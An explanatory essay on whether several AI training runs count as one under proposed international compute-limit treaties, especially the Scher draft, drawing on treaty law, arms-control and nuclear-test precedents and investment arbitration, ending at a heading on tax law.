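# When several AI training runs count as one under a treaty limit

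## Training limits and what counts as one run

A training limit is a legal ceiling on the computation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have drafted several international agreements around such a ceiling, most of them out of fear that a state or company could build an AI system that people could not control. As of October 2026, none of these drafts is in force, nor is any other binding international limit on training.

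*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations, a measure of computation. But developers rarely build a model in one unbroken computation. They stop and resume training, refine a finished model months later, train several models side by side and merge them, or use a large model to teach a small one. A developer can stay below the limit at every stage and still exceed it in total, and whether this would break the treaty depends on what counts as one run.

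### How developers train a model and count the work

A language model is a neural network, a long series of calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. During training, a program feeds the network text in small pieces called tokens (whole words or fragments of words). It compares the network's prediction of each next token with the real one and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Using the finished model to answer questions, called inference, does not change the parameters.

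A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed and says nothing about how long anyone runs it. For the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

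Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, spread over two passes through the network. To predict a token, the chip does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 FLOP. To work out how each parameter should change, it runs the calculation backwards, which takes about twice as many operations and adds 4 FLOP. A network with 10 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^10 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP. This rough estimate leaves out failed experiments, and for networks that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, engineers count only that fraction. Because the estimate adds up the FLOP for each token, training a given network on 10 trillion tokens takes as many FLOP in one session as in two sessions of 5 trillion.

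Most of the computation has traditionally gone into pre-training, the first large stage of training on general text. In post-training, developers then refine the model for a purpose, for example by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Training an existing model on another large body of general text is called continued pre-training. All of this relies on checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's parameters. Developers save them throughout training so that they can restart from the latest one after a crash. Anyone with a checkpoint can also resume training from it a year later. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", usually a larger model, and the student ends up more capable than its own training compute would suggest.

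### Why the proposals limit computation

The drafters are worried about capability and use FLOP as a proxy for it. Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). In a post on the choice of numbers, MIRI says the main reason is that a developer can estimate FLOP before training starts, while nobody can measure what a model can do until it exists, and by then containing it may be impossible. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and adds two more reasons. More training compute tends to go with more capability, a pattern that researchers describe with empirical "scaling laws". Compute also runs on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain, so states can detect it, deny access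 to it and count it.

Training compute is only a loose stand-in for capability. Scaling laws hold training methods and data quality fixed, but both are improving. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year, and suspects that the recent rate is faster. At the threefold rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP in two years would match the capability of a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP now. No one knows how much compute a dangerous system would take. MIRI describes its limit as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP, with the methods and data available before the agreement, is too little to produce superintelligence.

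The reasons for choosing FLOP lead to different counts when a developer splits training into several runs. Predicting capability requires counting all the FLOP that went into the model, while an inspector checking in advance can more conveniently use the estimate for the run about to start.

### The limits in published proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or their verification and finds that four set a numerical limit. These are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) and the proposal by Scher and colleagues. The table gives the limits as Koopmanschap and Barten list them.

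| Proposal | Bans training above | Separate ban on post-training above | Requires a licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | none, but a licence for changes that increase capability | 10^25 FLOP (licence) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | none | 10^25 FLOP (licence) |

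The bans differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues set theirs a little below the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and they count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. MIRI estimates that a run at that level costs around a million dollars. Scholefield and colleagues found that earlier proposals begin to regulate at levels from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Miotti and Aguirre also cap processing speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second. These caps slow a developer down but don't settle which computations count toward the total.

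Two limits set at the same number could still count different computation. Scholefield and colleagues report a disagreement over whether a threshold should cover only pre-training or also the computation that developers spend on post-training and on running the model. A tribunal would also face a dispute over whether two computations of the same type belong to one count.

### The text of the Scher draft

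Scher and colleagues wrote a full treaty text of fifteen articles with commentary, so a reader can check how it would handle a training run split into parts. The treaty would create a coalition under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. It would also create a Coalition Technical Body to run inspections and maintain the technical rules.

Article II defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". Its examples include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, large hyperparameter searches (in which a developer trains many variants of a network to find the best settings) and curriculum training (in which the material changes in stages). The list is so broad that no developer could argue that fine-tuning isn't training. Under the same article, inspectors convert the operations to a standard 16-bit format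 or take the raw number, whichever is higher, so that using less precise 8-bit numbers doesn't lower a developer's count. The definition includes no test for where one process ends and the next begins.

Article IV then attaches consequences to three levels:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold, every training run is illegal unless the Technical Body grants an exception, for instance for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.
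- For post-training the ceiling is 10^23 FLOP per run.
- Above 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, a state must report the run before it starts, with the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.

Anyone may train with less than 10^22 FLOP without asking permission. Sixteen H100s, a widely used type of AI chip, would take about a week to reach that level and two years to reach the level at which training is banned.

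The draft agreement defines post-training as any training run that comes after a model's pre-training, and it also includes all training of an AI that existed before the agreement. The second part deals with models whose parameters are already public. Scher and colleagues reason that states cannot stop people from using these models but can stop large modifications to them. A developer who trains an old model on trillions of tokens of general text is therefore doing post-training under the draft, whatever the developer calls it. For DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the post-training ceiling of 10^23 FLOP permits a run of about 2.5 per cent of the original training. However, the ceiling applies to "any post-training run", in the singular, so ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each would all comply, even though together they would add 9 × 10^23 FLOP, nine times the ceiling.

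### Looking for a rule that adds runs together

Article V guards against splitting hardware. It requires states to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored facility. Paragraph 3 forbids them to "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to evade this duty or to bring a cluster below the defined size. Paragraph 2 bars owners from networking their small unmonitored stocks of chips into a larger cluster or rotating them among sites to defeat monitoring. Articles II and IV have no equivalent rules for training, since they neither forbid a developer to divide a run to stay under 10^24 FLOP nor require inspectors to add one run's FLOP to another's.

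The closest thing to a rule against splitting runs is in Article VIII, which restricts research into "training methods specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds in Article IV". This shows that the drafters were concerned about evasion, but a developer who pauses a run, saves a checkpoint and resumes later has invented no method and done no research. The list of approved techniques could do more, because the Technical Body might leave out distillation or model merging. However, that would exclude the technique from monitored runs of every size, and a developer who split a run using approved techniques would still comply. Article VIII also bars states from assisting prohibited research, which the commentary says makes each state responsible when people divide the research among several countries. The drafters therefore addressed dividing up chips and research, but not runs.

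Other articles supply evidence or procedure. Article VII lets inspectors record what monitored chips do and rerun declared workloads, and they could use this to reconstruct a model's whole history. Article XIII lets the Technical Body test finished models. If a model built in pieces proved unexpectedly capable, the tests could justify a lower threshold for the future. Under Article III, the head of the Technical Body can make an urgent change to a FLOP threshold that takes effect at once and lasts thirty days without the Council's approval. The articles on chip production, verification of research bans, whistleblowers and amendment have no bearing on adding runs together.

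Article XI sends disputes to the Executive Council but contains no criteria for deciding what counts as a single run. A state may raise "ambiguous situations" as well as suspected breaches, and the accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand that the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". The Council takes "proactive" decisions by consensus, but the draft doesn't specify whether a finding of violation is one of them. If it is, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

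Under Article II, anyone who develops AI without authorisation and in breach of the Article IV limits is presumed to be aiming at superintelligence. Article XII allows states, as a last resort, to respond to activities with that aim by sabotaging, seizing or bombing the hardware. If counting two runs as one puts the developer in breach of Article IV, the presumption applies unless the Technical Body had authorised the work. Another state then has a treaty argument for using force that it would not have if the runs were counted separately.

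### Two runs of 6 × 10^23 FLOP

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains the 10-billion-parameter network from the worked estimate on 10 trillion tokens of general text from January to March, using 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and saves a checkpoint. In June the developer loads the checkpoint and trains on another 10 trillion tokens of similar text, using another 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Each computation uses 60 per cent of the 10^24 FLOP limit, but together they use 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

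If each run is counted separately, the developer has complied, because the ban covers "any training run" above the threshold and no run exceeded it. The draft calls post-training "a training run executed after a model's pre-training", which implies that successive trainings of one model are separate runs. States report each run separately, and inspectors approve each one separately. The drafters wrote an anti-splitting rule for chips but not for training, which looks deliberate. Fairness also strongly supports this reading, since a developer who may face an attack under Article XII should be able to tell from the text, before starting, whether the work is legal.

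On a whole-model reading, the developer has broken the limit. A "computational process" must be able to survive an interruption, because every long run stops and restarts from checkpoints. If a pause were enough to begin a new run, any developer could avoid the ban by pausing. The definition already counts a hyperparameter search as a training run, although it trains many variants, and counts curriculum training, which proceeds in stages. The commentary also describes Article IV as setting thresholds by "the total operations used to train an AI", and Article XV, on withdrawal, refers to "systems above the Agreement thresholds", as if the threshold were a property of the finished system. Scher and colleagues say the purpose of the limit is to stop models from becoming dangerously capable, and the June tokens improve the model whether or not the developer paused training in April and May.

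I find neither reading plainly wrong on the words.

The Scher draft also has a post-training ceiling, which would probably settle this example without adding separate runs together. If the June computation is a separate run that follows the model's pre-training, it is post-training, and its 6 × 10^23 FLOP is six times that ceiling. If it is still pre-training, it most naturally continues the January run, and the total passes 10^24 FLOP. The developer could call June a separate pre-training run, but Article II reserves pre-training for the run by which parameters are "initially optimized", and the parameters had already been through that by June. The developer could also point to the commentary, which describes the post-training ceiling as meant for models older than the agreement, but the definition itself is not limited to those models.

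Inspectors might also stop the June run before it reached a tribunal. Both runs fall in the monitored band, so either the American or the Chinese inspector could withhold approval. But refusal is discretionary and does not settle whether a run that went ahead was a breach. The required report does not expressly include the FLOP already used to train the starting checkpoint, though the Technical Body may ask for more documents. *Article IV* of an online version of the draft is looser, because a run is approved if the inspecting agency neither responds nor asks for more time within 30 days. The definitions in the online *Article II* are nearly identical to the paper's and also have no rule for adding runs together.

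The other three proposals have no separate ban on post-training, at least as Koopmanschap and Barten list them, so no such ban would prohibit a larger version of the example, with two runs of 6 × 10^24 FLOP against Al Ramiah's limit, or two of 6 × 10^26 against Miotti's or Aguirre's. Under the Scher draft, too, whether several runs count as one matters if the facts change slightly. After the January run, the developer could carry out five post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP, each under the post-training ceiling, and reach a total of 1.05 × 10^24. Or the developer could train two networks at the same time, at 6 × 10^23 FLOP each, and merge them afterwards. The post-training ceiling would not apply, because neither run comes after the other's pre-training.

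## Circumvention in international law and arms control

If another government accused the developer's home state of a breach for allowing the January and June runs, it would have to rely on general international law, because the Scher draft has no clause against splitting up runs. General international law applies between states unless their treaty excludes it. Courts have dealt with treaty evasion for about a century. Arms control negotiators have more often tried to prevent it in the treaty text, and in one case they wrote an exact rule for adding separate events together.

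### Good faith and the purpose of a limit

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) contains the rules that international courts use to interpret and apply treaties. China is a party to it, but the United States never ratified it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, still applied the convention's rule on interpretation in a case against the United States, *LaGrand* (2001), because that rule is also customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Article 26 requires states to perform their treaties in good faith. Article 31 requires interpreters to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose.

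A tribunal can therefore use a treaty's purpose only to choose between meanings that the text allows. For example, the Scher definition can be read to mean either that the January run ended at the checkpoint or that it continued in June.

The draft's purpose favours the accuser, but not completely. Scher and colleagues present the agreement as a way to halt dangerous advances in capability "while preserving access to current, safe AI applications", and the accused state would rely on that second aim. Their summary of the proposal helps the accuser, because it describes the restriction on training as "operationalized as total training FLOP". If negotiators had put that phrase on record during real talks, Article 32 of the Convention would let a tribunal consult it to settle an ambiguity.

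Good faith governs how a state carries out a duty it already has. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the ICJ said that good faith obliges the parties to apply a treaty reasonably and in a way that lets its purpose be realised. But in *Border and Transborder Armed Actions* (1988), between Nicaragua and Honduras, it had said that good faith "is not in itself a source of obligation where none would otherwise exist". If the treaty limits only individual runs, good faith does not extend that limit to the whole model.

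Under the related doctrine of abuse of rights, a state may not use a legal freedom to escape an obligation. The most useful authority is *Free Zones* (1932), decided by the ICJ's predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice. Treaties from the end of the Napoleonic wars required France to keep its customs line back from the Swiss border near Geneva, although France could still police that border. The Court held that France must not evade the obligation by putting up a customs barrier "under the guise of a control cordon", but added that it could not presume an abuse. In *German Interests in Polish Upper Silesia* (1926), the same court had considered sales of state property that Germany made before handing territory to Poland. It held that Germany kept the right to sell until the transfer, and that whoever alleged misuse of that right had to prove it.

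*Free Zones* helps against disguised continuations. If the June computation is simply the rest of the January one, calling it a new run changes nothing, just as a barrier that collects duties is a customs barrier whatever France calls it. The case helps much less against a developer who actually finished one model and later decided to improve it, because that developer has disguised nothing and the accuser would be asking the tribunal to forbid the result itself.

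### Reading limits on states narrowly

The accused state would answer that it agreed only to a limit on runs. In *Lotus* (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice said that restrictions on the independence of states "cannot therefore be presumed". The ICJ applied similar reasoning to weapons in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), finding no rules that limit a sovereign state's level of armaments except those the state has accepted, by treaty or otherwise.

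A tribunal may also have to leave a gap open even when a state is deliberately exploiting it. The peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania after the Second World War sent disputes to commissions of three. Each side would name one member, and the UN Secretary-General could appoint the third if the two sides failed to agree on one. The three governments refused to name anybody. In its *Peace Treaties* opinions (1950), the ICJ advised that the refusal was a breach, but that the Secretary-General still could not appoint a third member to a commission that lacked a second. The Court said its duty was to interpret the treaties, not to revise them. The disputes procedure collapsed as a result.

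Yet international courts have refused to let the narrow approach override clear words. In *Wimbledon* (1923), Germany had barred a ship carrying munitions to Poland from the Kiel Canal, which the Treaty of Versailles opened to all nations at peace with Germany. The Permanent Court accepted that it should read limits on sovereignty restrictively in case of doubt, but not where doing so would contradict a treaty's plain terms and destroy what they had granted. The ICJ went further in 2009, in a case between Costa Rica and Nicaragua about navigation on the San Juan River. It agreed that limits on sovereignty should not be presumed, but said this did not mean that treaty provisions imposing such limits must be read restrictively from the outset.

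After the 2009 judgment, the accused state could not win by arguing that a training limit restricts its freedom. Its better argument, from *Peace Treaties*, is that some readings go too far to count as interpretation. Reading "any training run" to cover an interrupted run is interpretation, but it is much harder to say the same of a reading that covers every computation that ever contributed to a model, including runs by other people years earlier. The January and June runs fall between these two cases. They share a developer and a network and use similar data, but they are separated by months and a finished checkpoint.

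### Several lawful acts that make one breach

The International Law Commission, a body of lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly to develop and codify international law, completed its Articles on State Responsibility in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law. Article 15 covers a breach through "a series of actions or omissions defined in aggregate as wrongful". The breach occurs when an act, taken together with the earlier ones, is enough to complete the wrong. It then extends back to the first act in the series.

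The article seems to fit split training well. In the two-run example, the developer passes 10^24 FLOP after using 4 × 10^23 in June, two thirds of the way through the second run. A composite breach would occur then and date from January. Several points in the Commission's commentary would also help the accuser. The acts may happen at the same time or one after another. The series need not be finished, and an interruption does not prevent a finding of breach if enough acts have taken place. The Commission dated the breach from the first act because it thought the prohibition would otherwise lose its effectiveness.

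The difficulty lies in the words "defined in aggregate". According to the commentary, Article 15 is limited to obligations that concern "some aggregate of conduct and not individual acts as such". Its examples are genocide, apartheid, crimes against humanity, systematic racial discrimination and systematic discrimination that a trade agreement prohibits. In each case, the primary rule, which sets out what a state must or must not do, already describes a pattern. Article 15 is a secondary rule, which determines when and for how long a state has broken a primary one. In the Commission's words, even the number of acts needed for a breach depends on "the formulation and purpose of the primary rule".

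The commentary illustrates the limit with *Ireland v. United Kingdom* (1978), about the ill-treatment of detainees in Northern Ireland. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that Ireland could complain of a practice, made up of many similar and connected breaches, which spared Ireland some procedural steps. But the Court held that a practice "does not of itself constitute a violation separate from such breaches". In the training case the individual runs are lawful, so there are no breaches to make up a practice.

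Article 15 can apply *within* a training run because a FLOP limit is already an aggregate rule. No single operation is unlawful, and the breach consists of performing more than 10^24 of them. But Article 15 doesn't determine which operations belong to the same run. An accuser has to find that in the treaty, and so cannot rely on Article 15 alone to add runs together. If the treaty limited the total computation behind a model, Article 15 would determine when the breach occurred and its starting date.

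Other parts of the same articles restrict the accuser as well:

- *Checkpoints.* Under Article 14 an act does not continue merely because its effects do. The survival of the January checkpoint therefore doesn't mean that the January run was still going in May.
- *Plans.* In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* the ICJ separated a wrongful act from preparations for it, and held that Czechoslovakia had committed no breach by its diversion scheme until it actually dammed the Danube. On that approach, a written plan for both runs would not make January a breach if the developer never started the June run.
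- *Dates.* Under Article 13 a state must be bound by the obligation when it acts. If the treaty entered into force in April, the series would start with June, at 6 × 10^23 FLOP. A tribunal could still use the January run as evidence of the facts or of intent.
- *Borders.* Article 16 makes a state responsible for knowingly helping another state commit a wrongful act. If one state hosts the January run and a second state hosts the June run, neither has committed a wrong that the other could assist, unless the treaty itself adds the runs up across borders.

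### The SALT II clause and the dispute over it

Negotiators can write a rule against circumvention into the treaty itself. The best-known attempt in arms control is in SALT II, the treaty from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which limited long-range missiles, their launchers and heavy bombers. President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Vienna on 18 June 1979. In Article XII, each party undertook "not to circumvent the provisions of this Treaty", through other states "or in any other manner", according to the American Presidency Project's text of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*.

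The SALT II clause on circumvention was a compromise over weapons transfers to allies. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) had separate articles on non-circumvention and non-transfer. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on passing strategic weapons technology to other countries, mainly to keep American cruise missiles away from the European members of NATO. By the spring of 1978 it was reportedly ready to drop that ban in return for a general clause on circumvention.

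Each side then claimed that the provision supported its position. According to the Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II*, an American think tank's account from the time of the negotiations, the Soviets reportedly held that any transfer of cruise missiles or their technology would circumvent the agreement, while the United States insisted that the provision would not prevent transfers. After the signing, the United States told its allies that Article XII only made explicit a duty that every state accepts when it joins a treaty, and that it imposed no additional obligation and would not disturb existing cooperation within NATO.

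In a dispute over split training, the American position could help either side. If the duty not to circumvent exists without a clause, then a treaty that omits the clause still contains the duty, which would help an accuser under the Scher draft. But the United States also held that the clause did not broaden any of the treaty's specific obligations, so on its view a tribunal would still have to decide what "any training run" prohibits. On the Soviet view, a general clause can reach conduct that no specific article covers. An AI treaty that copied Article XII would be open to the same disagreement.

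No tribunal ever ruled on Article XII, the non-circumvention clause of SALT II. The Standing Consultative Commission, the treaty's forum for compliance questions, consisted of the two parties and had no judge. The treaty also never entered into force. On 3 January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay its consideration, and the United States never ratified it, as the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* recounts. Both states were still bound not to defeat its object and purpose until they made clear that they would not become parties, a duty also found in Article 18 of the Vienna Convention. The Los Angeles Times article *Treaties* reports that the Reagan administration and the Kremlin agreed in 1981 to abide by the provisions anyway. Article XII is therefore a model for wording, but there is almost no record of how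 it works in practice.

SALT II had to settle when a modified missile counted as a new one, a question that resembles the training problem. The treaty let each side deploy only one new type of light intercontinental missile, so a state could gain an extra type by passing off a new missile as an old one. The parties agreed that a missile was new if it differed from those flight-tested as of 1 May 1979 in its number of stages or type of propellant, or if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight (roughly, the payload it can deliver) differed by more than 5 per cent.

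The fixed date prevented a state from exceeding the tolerance through a series of small changes. If a state made a missile 4 per cent longer and later lengthened it by another 4 per cent, each step would be within the tolerance, but the result would be about 8 per cent longer than the 1979 missile and would count as new. Without the date, a state could have compared each version only with its predecessor and kept lengthening the missile indefinitely. The draft's post-training ceiling has this weakness because it measures every run afresh.

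The missile rule still led to a dispute in the 1980s, when the Soviet Union tested the SS-25 and described it as a permitted modernisation of an older missile, the SS-13. The United States said it was a forbidden second new type, with a throw-weight more than 5 per cent above the SS-13's. The two governments disagreed about the throw-weight of the older missile. A training rule with a percentage in it would lead to the same kind of dispute whenever nobody had reliable records of the original run.

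SALT II also avoided some questions of proof by counting equipment by type. If one launcher had launched a missile with several independently aimed warheads in a test, every launcher of that type counted against the limit for such missiles, and nobody had to show what a particular silo contained. A similar presumption applied to aircraft, but a state could rebut it by pointing to observable differences showing that a plane could not perform the mission that made its type count.

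### How the nuclear test treaties add explosions together

The closest precedent for adding up training runs comes from two treaties on underground nuclear explosions. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, prohibits underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, the explosive energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. As with a FLOP limit on training runs, applying this limit requires a definition of a single test.

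The 1990 Protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty defines a test as either a single underground explosion at a test site, or two or more explosions there within a circle 2 kilometres in diameter and a total of 0.1 second. A test's yield is the combined yield of its explosions. Two 100-kiloton devices that explode a kilometre apart and within a twentieth of a second of each other therefore count as one 200-kiloton test, which breaches the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. If the second device explodes a full second after the first, they count as two lawful tests.

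That treaty covers only weapon tests, and both countries also wanted to use nuclear explosions for engineering, such as digging canals. A state could have called an oversized weapon test an excavation. The 1976 *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes*, known as the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, prevents this. According to the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's text, all underground nuclear explosions outside the national test sites count as peaceful and must satisfy the treaty's rules, whatever the state says they were for. Its definition of a group is much wider than the 1990 one. Two or more explosions form a group if each follows the last within five seconds and if straight lines of no more than 40 kilometres each can connect all the sites.

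| | Protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1990) | Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty (1976) |
|---|---|---|
| Explosions covered | Weapon tests at declared test sites | All underground explosions elsewhere |
| Counted together in time | Within 0.1 second in total | No gap of more than 5 seconds between successive explosions |
| Counted together in space | Within a circle 2 km across | Sites connected by lines of up to 40 km each |
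| Limit for one explosion | 150 kilotons | 150 kilotons |
| Limit for the aggregate | 150 kilotons | 150 kilotons, or up to 1,500 if observers can identify and measure each explosion |

The 1990 Protocol sets a window for the whole test, whereas the 1976 treaty requires only that each explosion in a group be near another. Under the 1976 treaty, ten explosions could form one group even if the first and last were 45 seconds apart and the most distant pair were 360 kilometres apart. This chain definition is harder to evade, because a state cannot get outside it just by adding one more explosion at the end. A chain can also grow very large, and the treaty caps a group's total yield at 1,500 kilotons, equal to ten explosions at the individual limit.

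The treaties also use the sum differently. For weapon tests, it must not exceed 150 kilotons. A group of peaceful explosions may exceed that total, but it is then subject to stricter verification, and observers must be able to tell the explosions apart and determine the yield of each. The parties worried that one oversized device could be hidden among smaller ones. A state must announce any peaceful explosion above 35 kilotons at least 180 days before it begins placing the devices in the ground, and must give the number of devices, the yield of each and the purpose of the project. For groups above 150 kilotons, the other side may set up a local network of seismic stations to count the explosions and may measure each yield from the speed of the shock front through the rock.

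The negotiators could base these boundaries on physics. An explosion releases its energy in a tiny fraction of a second, so there is little room to argue about when it ends. The energy travels through the ground as seismic waves, which instruments thousands of kilometres away can record without the tester's cooperation. If two devices go off nearly together, their waves overlap and a distant station may record them as one event. The 1976 treaty's limits of five seconds and 40 kilometres fit this well, since compressional waves just below the earth's crust travel at around 8 kilometres a second and cover 40 kilometres in about five seconds. For weapon tests, the aggregate rule also prevents a state from excusing an explosion that registers as 200 kilotons by claiming it was two 100-kiloton explosions fired together.

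Yields remained hard to measure. The two countries did not bring the treaties into force until 11 December 1990, sixteen years after signing the first. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017), ratification followed joint experiments in which each side's experts assessed the other's methods of measuring yield. The parties had also recorded an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because designers cannot predict yields exactly.

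A training limit could add up FLOP as these treaties add up kilotons, but it could not use their limits on time and distance to decide which runs count together. No energy from one explosion remains to enlarge a later one, whereas a checkpoint keeps everything that training put into it for as long as it is stored. If a rule counted together only runs less than 90 days apart, a developer could avoid it by waiting 91 days. A distance limit would be even less useful, because a developer can send a checkpoint to another continent over a network. A training run also gives off no signal that would show an outsider whether it began from random numbers or from last year's model. An inspector would need the developer's records or would have to watch the chips. A treaty that adds runs together would therefore have to specify what must pass from one run to another to connect them, such as parameters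 or training data.

The precedent also gives the accused state its strongest historical argument. When two governments wanted separate explosions to count as one, they specified how close in space and time the explosions had to be instead of relying on good faith. Explosions farther apart than that counted separately, so a state could lawfully carry out a hundred 150-kiloton tests and use what it learned from each in the next. The accused state could argue that a treaty with no such rule for training runs therefore counts each run separately.

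The accuser can fairly reply that two 100-kiloton tests on different days do not make a 200-kiloton bomb, so the purpose of the yield limit did not require the parties to add them. The nuclear treaties therefore aggregate tests about as far as their purpose requires. Two training runs on the same parameters do make a single, more heavily trained model, and a tribunal that followed the treaties' logic would ask how far the purpose of the training limit requires adding runs. Still, the parties to the nuclear treaties decided where aggregation should stop, and a tribunal would have to decide this for them after the event.

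### Inferring purpose from design and timing

The test treaties apply regardless of why a state placed its explosions close together. Where a treaty lacks fixed criteria like theirs, a tribunal may have to decide whether there was a genuine reason for dividing an activity into parts. Two decisions show how judges do this without having to know what anyone was thinking.

Australia brought *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) against Japan before the International Court of Justice. The 1946 whaling convention allows a government to license the killing of whales "for purposes of scientific research", and a moratorium on commercial whaling has applied since the 1980s. From 2005 Japan licensed a research programme that aimed to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. Australia argued that this was commercial whaling presented as research.

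The Court asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated scientific aims, and did not decide what Japanese officials really wanted. It found that Japan had hardly studied whether non-lethal methods would work, had not properly explained its sample sizes, and had set no end date for the programme. The catch was also far below the plan, with 18 fin whales in the first seven seasons and no humpbacks. Japan still claimed that the research was producing useful results, which suggested that it had not needed the planned numbers. The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales and led to two peer-reviewed papers. The Court held by twelve votes to four that the licences fell outside the exception for scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke them.

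The Court refused to use the convention's purpose to read the exception either narrowly or broadly, because the preamble mentions both conservation, which Australia had stressed, and the sustainable use of whales, which Japan had stressed. It then gave the words their ordinary meaning and applied an objective test. A tribunal interpreting the Scher draft, which also has two aims, could do the same.

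For training runs, the equivalent would be to compare a developer's account of each run with how the developer designed it, using the reports that the draft requires before monitored runs. If the developer wrote the January code for 20 trillion tokens and the run stopped at 10 trillion, the claim that January was a complete project looks weak. If the developer tested the January model, released it to customers and planned the June run in response to their complaints, the claim looks much stronger. But the Court looked for a purpose because the whaling convention's exception uses that word, whereas the Scher definition of a training run depends on what the computation does to the parameters. The *Whaling* test would fit best where the draft itself makes an exception for certain uses, such as medical technology. To apply it to the boundary between runs, a tribunal would first have to justify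 considering purpose.

Japan's response also shows the limits of a design test. The country started a redesigned Antarctic programme in the 2015–16 season, with a quota of 333 minke whales, and left the whaling convention in 2019.

The decision in *Philip Morris Asia v. Australia* (2015) depended on the timing of a corporate acquisition. In April 2010 the Australian government announced that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes. In February 2011 Philip Morris Asia, a Hong Kong company, acquired the group's Australian businesses from a Swiss affiliate. Hong Kong's investment treaty with Australia allowed companies to bring claims before international arbitrators, and later in 2011 the company used it to challenge the packaging law.

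The arbitrators refused to hear the case. They held that an investor abuses its rights by bringing such a claim after changing its corporate structure to gain a treaty's protection when a specific dispute was foreseeable. They considered a dispute foreseeable when there is a reasonable prospect that the measure in question will materialise, and there had been one since the announcement. The arbitrators described the threshold for finding abuse as high, but they did not require proof of bad faith. They looked for another reason for the restructuring, and the company failed to show that tax or other business considerations had been decisive.

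Restructuring for legal advantage is not itself an abuse. In *Mobil v. Venezuela* (2010), another investment tribunal had called it legitimate for a company to reorganise to gain treaty protection against future disputes. The date of a reorganisation separates legitimate cases from abusive ones, and a tribunal can establish it from documents. In AI training, timing would count against a developer who planned one run of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP before the treaty and split it in half afterwards. It would count for little against a developer who designed a smaller model from the start, even though that developer also acted because of the limit, as everyone who complies with a limit does.

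The outcomes also differ. Philip Morris lost the chance to bring a claim but had broken no rule by restructuring. If a tribunal used abuse of rights to disregard the gap between the January and June runs, it would add them together and find the state in breach of a limit that neither run had exceeded. International courts have often used good faith to stop a state from enjoying a right it has abused, but they have been much more reluctant to use it to create the obligation that the state is accused of breaking.

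## How tax and banking law join divided transactions

International courts hesitate to find a breach by disregarding the way a state has divided its conduct, but tax courts regularly do something similar. The tax on a deal often depends on its form, so taxpayers have a reason to divide one deal into several. American and British judges have spent decades working out when to treat the parts as one. They had an advantage that a treaty tribunal would lack, because a legislature that dislikes a tax ruling can change the statute the next year, while changing a treaty takes the agreement of other governments.

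### A company that existed for six days

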